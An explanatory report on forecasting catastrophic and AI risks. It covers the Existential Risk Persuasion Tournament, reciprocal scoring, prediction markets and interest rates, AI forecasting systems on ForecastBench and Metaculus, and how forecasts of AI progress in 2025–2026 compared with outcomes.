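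Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' forecasts, has accepted much of this. In *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, written for the company, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. The winning algorithm also used forecasts from ordinary volunteers. They stand by the 34.7% advantage of the project's best method over the analysts' market, which is fair if the figure is taken to measure the method rather than the people.

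Volunteers with no secret information matched the professionals when both groups traded in markets, which is still impressive. The contest also gives good evidence that some people are consistently better forecasters than others, and that combining forecasts carefully makes them much more accurate. There is much less evidence that generalists beat specialists. In their search, technicalities and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

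### The tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the XPT brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast answers to 59 questions, many with several deadlines. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in biology, nuclear weapons, climate or general long-run risk.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of argument. Finally, everyone saw what the other merged teams had written. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, for persuasive explanations, and for predicting what other participants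 would say.

The final medians were still far apart:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| A natural pathogen kills more than 1% within five years | 3.62% | 8.14% |

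"Extinction" here includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The groups mostly agreed on questions with plenty of past data, such as global warming or how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they disagreed about events that had never happened.

The gap between the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts affects what some decisions should be. Clancy used the forecasts to ask whether a funder should try to speed up science, given that faster science may also bring engineered pandemics sooner. The superforecasters' figures imply that it should, unless it puts an enormous value on the distant future. In one version of the model, the experts' figures imply that it should not if it values that future at more than a hundred years of present welfare. The gap matters less for other decisions.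 When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the organisers.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants, who could earn money by persuading others. Several participants blamed the format, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies from anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought that the debate was spread over too many questions. McCluskey also noticed nobody in the discussions with substantial expertise in machine learning, and found that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype.

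A later study is evidence against blaming the format alone. The institute brought together 22 people, half very worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group typically put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that by the end they understood each other's arguments well but had barely converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the best one they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

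The worried group and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a terrible outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. So much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become dangerous. A sceptic who expects the danger to come later has reason to support slow, careful preparation, though not necessarily emergency measures.

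A survey after XPT also suggests that superforecasters and AI experts did not mainly disagree about the arrival of AGI. The superforecasters who answered it had given a median probability of 0.225% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. When asked to assume AGI by 2070, they gave 1%, while the AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The assumption shrank the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of it must come from different views of what would happen once AGI existed.

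*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions too distant for any result to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits this explanation but would also fit a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only later. Even if both sides were clinging to their views, that does not show which side was nearer the truth.

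### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, counting each deadline as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and that the small differences between groups could easily have been due to chance.

The superforecasters and the experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. On three written tests of AI systems, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities between 7% and 20%, and the experts between 21% and 44%.

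By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The specialists' greater accuracy on AI may therefore reflect optimism about the technology they work on rather than better foresight.

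Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions favoured these rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation and probably beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Members of the public did far worse, with scores that would have put them near the third percentile of the tournament.

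The early results have not shown which group to trust about extinction. Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-run risk. The test had only 38 questions, several of them about the same surge in AI, so it could have missed a real but modest link. The next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

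### Why a good record settles little about rare events

Suppose that an adviser in 2022 thought the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% equally likely to be the true risk of extinction by AI, and that humanity is still here in 2100. Survival had a 99.62% chance on the first figure and a 97% chance on the second. The adviser's confidence in the superforecasters should rise from 50% to

0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%

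which is hardly worth waiting 78 years for.

More questions would help, by the same arithmetic as for years without an accident. With 100 comparable and independent questions, the chance that none of the events happens is about 5% (0.97^100) if the true rate is 3%, and about 68% (0.9962^100) if it is 0.38%. If none happened, that would favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1, and it would take around 112 such questions to reach 20 to 1. A single event would favour the higher rate by about 8 to 1.

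Researchers cannot ask a hundred independent questions about extinction, but they can ask about smaller disasters, such as an AI system shutting down a hospital or a laboratory leak that kills a dozen people. Someone who forecasts those well may still be wrong about extinction, and the questions would not be independent if one advance in AI made all of the disasters more likely. Testing whether someone's forecasts of 0.38% are well calibrated takes even longer, because only about one in 263 of the events would happen if they were.

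### Reciprocal scoring

The XPT organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the experts would forecast. Participants scored better the closer these predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts.

Forecasters can be rewarded for predicting their group's answer. The idea is that if everyone in the group is trying hard to be right, the best way to guess its answer is to work out the right answer oneself. Hadshar cites evidence that people who are good at predicting the group's answer are also more accurate on short-range questions. This method also avoids a problem with ordinary prizes, since nobody can collect one for correctly predicting extinction.

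In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower risks. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. It was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, compared with 3% among all AI experts. Taken at face value, this is a strong argument for the lower figures. Karger and colleagues add that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

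But the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may know each other's opinions better without knowing more about the future.

Reciprocal scoring also cannot detect a mistake that a whole group shares. Suppose the true risk is 5% and nearly everyone says 0.4%. Someone who repeats the common view gets an excellent score, and so does someone who privately believes 5% but knows what the others think. Someone who is right about the risk but doesn't know the others' views scores badly. The method gives people a reason to put work into a distant question, but a good score is much weaker evidence of who is right about extinction than a record of resolved forecasts would be.

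### How a price becomes a probability

A prediction market removes the need to choose forecasters, because anyone with money can bet on their opinion. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. Someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to make 10 cents on each contract, and buys. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until nobody willing to stake more money expects to gain by it. If the price settles at 35 cents, it can be read as a forecast that the event has roughly a 35% chance.

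The evidence on how markets compare with other methods is mixed. Tetlock and colleagues found that markets and teams helped forecasters about equally. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying that markets beat ordinary teams by about 20% and that teams of superforecasters beat markets by 15% to 30%. In their review, technicalities and Yagudin conclude that well-combined forecasts generally do better than markets with few traders. They expect the difference would be smaller if more money and more kinds of people entered the markets.

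Real-money exchanges have since grown much larger. Good Judgment has published a comparison of its superforecasters with prices on one of them, Polymarket, for the 2026 US Senate races. The company sells one of the two products it compared, so a buyer should ask who chose the races, dates and scoring rule, and whether they did so before the results were known. Senate races also tend to shift together with the national mood, so even a few dozen provide only a handful of independent tests.

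Markets have more trouble with distant events. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening within ten years, and government bonds pay 4% a year, so that $1 in bonds grows to $1.48. A trader who bets against the event ties up money for a decade, and should pay no more than

0.97 / 1.48 ≈ 66 cents

for a contract that pays $1 if the event does not happen. The price of the opposite contract could therefore climb to 34 cents before anyone had a good reason to push it down. In the other direction, nobody should pay more than 0.03 / 1.48 ≈ 2 cents for it. So the price could sit anywhere between 2 and 34 cents, and an adviser who read it as a probability could be wrong by a factor of ten. Some exchanges now pay interest on open bets, which narrows the range.

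Catastrophes distort prices further. A winning bet on human extinction is worthless, because nobody is left to pay it or to spend the money. Traders should therefore sell such a contract at any price above zero, however likely they think extinction is, so a low price isn't evidence that they think the risk is low. For a disaster that most people survive, the price may overstate the risk, because the contract works as insurance. If traders value a dollar twice as much after the disaster as they would without it, a contract that pays $1 on a 3% risk should trade at nearly 6 cents.

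### What interest rates imply about transformative AI

The bond market is far larger than any prediction market, and governments already borrow for thirty years or more. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that it should reveal what investors expect from transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In either case lenders would demand a higher real interest rate, which is the rate after allowing for inflation. In a standard economic model that rate is

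r = ρ + δ + θg

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer.

Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1, growth is 2% and the risk of extinction is negligible. The real rate is then 3%. If everyone expected AI to raise growth to 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%. If they expected growth to stay at 2% but saw a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, *δ* would be about 7% and the real rate about 10%. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, long-term real rates were below 2%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI in the next thirty years, whether it turned out well or badly. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

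Critics doubt that such a bet would correct interest rates. Someone who borrows heavily because they expect the world to end gains a few years of higher spending, but makes a trading profit only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend it. Few people could afford to hold a large losing position for a decade while waiting for that to happen. If most investors have not thought about transformative AI, rates can stay low for years.

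The model also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which lowers interest rates, even if the economy as a whole is about to boom. Rates also depend on government debt, ageing populations and central banks, so a rise would be hard to attribute to AI.

The interest-rate argument works only for large, near-term risks. An extinction risk of 3% spread over the 78 years to 2100 adds about 0.04 percentage points to the yearly interest rate, and a risk of 0.38% adds about 0.005. Ordinary movements in the bond market would hide both. Low interest rates are some evidence against a widespread belief that AI will transform or destroy the economy within a few years, but they don't help us choose between XPT's superforecasters and its experts.

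The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked instead at how American bond yields moved around major releases of AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, that would mean investors had come to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction. It could also mean that they had become more worried about their jobs, and we can't tell from the yields alone which explanation is right.

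## Forecasts made by AI systems

An AI system can answer a forecasting question in minutes for a few dollars, while hiring a team of superforecasters to answer it costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. By late 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence that they can forecast a rare disaster or the effect of a new law.

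### From question to probability

Most forecasting systems are programs that guide an ordinary language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, through a long piece of research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes how one of the best, from the company Cassi AI, works. The system splits the question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, retrieves documents, and drops any that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

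In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system used subagents, which are copies of the model that each research part of the problem. After five minutes it gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Its explanation was that several unlikely things would all have to happen. More than 200 viruses cause colds, for instance, and few people would keep using a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness.

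A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is some evidence that the forecasts are sound, but less than it seems, because systems built on similar models that read the same web pages can easily make the same mistake. Nobody will know the answer until 2040.

The main advantage of AI forecasting systems is thoroughness. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) estimates that a language model can do a week of a human forecaster's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville also lists faults, including overconfidence, misapplied probability and an inability to read some web pages. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. This change of mind is some evidence that the systems have improved,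 though de Neufville now works with Preseen.

### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which continually compares the accuracy of AI systems' forecasts, using superforecasters as the human standard. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half, market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. Dataset questions suit AI systems because looking up a lot of data and working out base rates helps in answering them.

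AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July the institute announced that several systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The p-value for Cassi's overall score was 0.41, meaning that equally good forecasters would often differ by that much by chance, so the result is consistent with parity but does not prove it.

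Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although teamwork and updating account for much of their accuracy. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute has to adjust both sides' scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that these adjustments get less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The objection is fair, but Good Judgment's own evidence that its forecasters still beat AI comes from client work, which it admits is a small sample.

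Market prices are a bigger complication. Human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment pointed out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much the prices help. ForecastBench tests its own simple models with and without them, on a scale where answering 50% every time earns 50 points. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and would have scored 70.9 by copying it. The best systems have search tools that these models lack, so they would presumably do better than them without a price, but nobody has published a comparable test.

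Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market price. 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus says the comparison uses the price that forecasters saw, but the calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more recent and harder to beat. Even against the older price that forecasters saw, three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than someone who copied it.

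The superforecasters also failed the strict test, so the AI systems' failure is not evidence against parity. But it suggests that a good score on market questions depends heavily on having a market price to start from, and most questions about technological risk have no market.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by recruiting professionals to compete in its FutureEval tournaments. It hides their forecasts from the AI systems, or bots. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, which it picks by their results on other questions. On a yes-or-no question the bots' score is

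100 × ln(*b* / *h*)

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

| Season | Bots' average score per question | Was the professionals' lead significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
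| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the right answer about 57% where the professionals gave it 70%. A score of −0.26 means that the bots gave it 69.8%. However, the contest is too small to detect modest differences. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analysed the spring tournament, in which the two teams had 99 questions in common and the margin of error was more than three points either way.

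Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot in the summer, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help; a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Metaculus hires out its professional forecasters, so it has some interest in their doing well, but its latest figures are not very favorable to them. When Good Judgment quoted Metaculus in July as saying that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", Metaculus had not yet published the spring result, which came out in September.

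### Conditional and causal questions

The questions in all these contests are mostly about what will happen. An official deciding whether to license a technology needs to know what will happen if the government licenses it, and what difference the licence would make. FutureSearch, Preseen and a third company, Mantic, already sell answers to such conditional questions. But Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers thought the systems had since improved but still trailed the best superforecasters.

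Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a policy would do, since a growing danger can itself prompt a licensing law. Some invented figures show how to correct for this:

| | Chance of this | Chance the law passes | Disaster with the law | Disaster without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger has visibly grown | 40% | 75% | 30% | 36% |
| Danger has not grown | 60% | 20% | 6% | 10% |

The law reduces the risk in both cases, yet the correct conditional forecasts are a 23% chance of disaster if the law passes and 14% if it does not. To find the effect of the law, a forecaster has to compare the risk with and without it across both rows, weighting each row by its chance. The risk is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 6% ≈ 16% with the law and 0.4 × 36% + 0.6 × 10% ≈ 20% without it.

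AI systems could do this on a scale that people cannot. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team, but an AI system could work through them all at a higher cost. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no study of how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that affects both the law and the disaster.

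### Replaying the world

Nobody can check a forecast of a law's effects by rerunning history without the law. The institute's *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) instead uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers stop a game at turn 60 and give the AI model a written report on it. They then copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play on to see what difference it makes.

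That paper reported only a small trial. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with a larger trial of 24 models. The researchers replayed each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times with different random events. If a city falls in 280 of the replays, the true probability is 28%, and they can score a forecast against that figure instead of a single yes-or-no outcome.

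The models were poor at conditional questions. When a new fact should have changed a probability by more than five percentage points, they moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount. On average, the new fact did not make their forecasts more accurate. No model beat a simple rule that ignored the fact and used the base rate from other games.

To test causal questions, Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic and asked models how many people would catch the disease if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population were vaccinated. Every model they ranked did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, but that baseline is easy to beat. When no one was vaccinated, only 7 of the 24 models beat a set of textbook equations that used the same report.

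These language models ran on low reasoning settings and without the research tools that commercial systems add, so commercial systems may do better. The models also received only a summary of each game, while the true probabilities depended on everything in the saved file. A game with fixed rules is also much simpler than a legislature.

### Rare events, fast growth and AI itself

Lee and colleagues tested AI models' forecasts of rare events in a simulated city. On 940 questions whose true probabilities averaged 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, and the more capable models overestimated by less. Part of the overestimation comes from the choice of questions. If researchers pick events because they are rare, anyone with incomplete information will tend to overestimate their probability.

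AI systems also struggle to forecast quantities that grow fast and then stop, which many worrying technologies produce. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of measles outbreaks, house prices before the 2008 crash and hyperinflation, and were more likely to project continued growth. One model's forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation, but its central estimate was about seven million times too high. Yes-or-no scoring hid the problem, because it penalises a wild overestimate no more than a slight one on the same side of the threshold.

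In a later study of the same measles records, however, Lee and colleagues found that outcomes were usually higher than the models predicted. In 82% of cases, the outcome exceeded a level that the models had given it only a 25% chance of exceeding. In the new Freeciv games, more capable models did better at every range. Perhaps models' forecasts are usually too low, and those of the strongest models are occasionally far too high. Either way, an adviser cannot fix the forecasts by shifting them all in one direction.

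Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. His example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year.

Alexander had also asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty slowing AI down, with technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave a probability of 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was too unusual for them, and admitted that he was rejecting their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views. He may be right, since nobody has scored these systems on many questions like it. But people could use the same argument to dismiss any unwelcome forecast about a new technology, so it is better to decide which questions to trust a system on before seeing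 its answers.

### Checks before buying or running a forecast

An AI system's record is better evidence of its skill if it made its forecasts before the events happened. Many developers test on past events instead, because that gives results immediately. But the model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search tool may return a page written after the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns about such leaks. A dated list of all the system's forecasts is also much better evidence than a selection of successes. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting exchange, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results.

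If an AI system had access to market prices, the useful figure is how much its forecasts improved on them. A buyer with a question that no market covers needs the system's scores on questions where it had no price.

Anyone can test whether an AI system's forecasts are coherent by asking for the probability of an event, asking in a fresh session for the probability that it will not happen, and then repeating both questions in different words. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it regardless of the outcome. For example, a system might give a disaster a 2% chance but give "no disaster" 90%, which implies a 10% chance of disaster. The paper's method takes the geometric mean of the two odds, 1 to 49 and 1 to 9, to get 1 to 21, or about 4.5%. For a budget decision, though, the fivefold gap between 2% and 10%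 matters more than this compromise figure. A system can also pass the test and still make inaccurate forecasts.

Finally, it helps to know what a forecasting system's maker gains from its answer. A forecasting company that also bets on markets may profit if its clients believe a particular number. Google DeepMind and xAI build forecasting systems as well as the AI models that governments may want to regulate. There is no public evidence that either has skewed a forecast, but a regulator asking about the dangers of AI can easily put the same question to models from several developers and see whether each one rates its own maker's products as less dangerous than the other models do.

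## Whose forecasts of AI progress have come true

Superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and the public have all made forecasts about AI for specific dates, and enough of those dates passed in 2025 and 2026 to compare the groups. Most people expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders mostly expected progress a little sooner than it came. Someone who took what the leaders expected within six months and allowed six to 18 months for it would have been quite accurate.

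Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics said the article repeated company hype, so he has something to gain from showing that the companies were nearly right. But he also lists his own misses, and many of the forecasts come from the LEAP panel, which publishes its results.

### Four measures of progress

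One of Todd's measures is a model's time horizon, the length of software task at which its success rate falls to a set level. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with a 50% success rate and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The LEAP organisers asked about the horizon at a stricter 80% success rate.

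| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
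| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most. According to the website Aigazine, only 23% of LEAP's experts thought AI would solve the benchmark by 2030.

The programming forecast failed fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had expected to take another five years. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. A comment under the institute's post notes that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. Scores on such a small set vary a lot, but the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to only two problems.

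Superforecasters were no further behind than the experts on the time horizon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters had also raised their ratings of AI's likely importance by 2040 more than the experts had. On a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 among panellists who answered twice, nine months apart. Todd's ranking is therefore a better guide to what these groups believed in 2025 than to what they believe now.

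Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before, though. In the XPT, they gave lower chances to the AI results than specialists did. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar outcome in an earlier contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most in that contest, and Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters did not.

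These results are weaker evidence than their number suggests. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all rose in the same surge, so a forecaster who missed the surge would have missed on all three. Forecasters have also not always underestimated progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed forecasts for 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers and judged them "just right" overall. An analysis on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, numbers of papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

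### Mathematics

The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1m for a solution to each of seven famous questions, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2024 mathematicians had solved only one. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of that rank in about 2054, according to Todd. The following year, LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030. OpenAI's system solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

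The two forecasts were closer than they look. If the chance is the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 means about 2.3% a year, and a 20% chance by the end of 2030 means about 4% a year. Either forecast implied roughly a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, so the Navier–Stokes solution alone would not prove that the researchers had reasoned badly. But Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so forecasters had evidently misjudged AI's ability at mathematics in general.

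Some forecasters came closer. In Mantic's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, a play-money market gave a 31% chance. A smaller market on nearly the same question, in Mantic's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, put 55% on the years 2025 to 2029. Thin markets can disagree this much because nobody gains real money by closing the gap. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. That question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so it may stay open long after the mathematics is settled.

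Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who predicted AI's breakthrough in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for saying it in public. But thousands of people make predictions about AI, and somebody was bound to be right about mathematics. One success picked out afterwards can't show whether Schmidt is a good forecaster. Judging that would require all of his dated predictions, with probabilities.

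Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, has a better-documented success. He and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed publicly about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a chance of at least 16% and Christiano 8%, so both thought it unlikely, but it happened. The result favours Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by about two to one, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

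There was good reason to expect AI to advance early in mathematics, because computers can check many mathematical answers and developers can therefore train a model by rewarding correct ones. Forecasters who predicted the breakthrough for this reason were not just lucky. Todd gave it too little weight and put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries.

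### The survey of 421 forecasters

People who follow AI closely did much better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast the coming year, and 421 replied. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, analysed the answers with the organisers. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

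| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the current rate | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
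| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Later answers were much higher and brought the overall median close to the actual result.

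Respondents expected about three times as much public concern as there was, but only about half the revenue. The organisers had given them a starting revenue figure of $4.7bn, which included an outdated figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By December, the companies were earning about $6.4bn a year. The low starting figure explains only part of the error. Revenue grew nearly fivefold, but many respondents expected it to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2bn.

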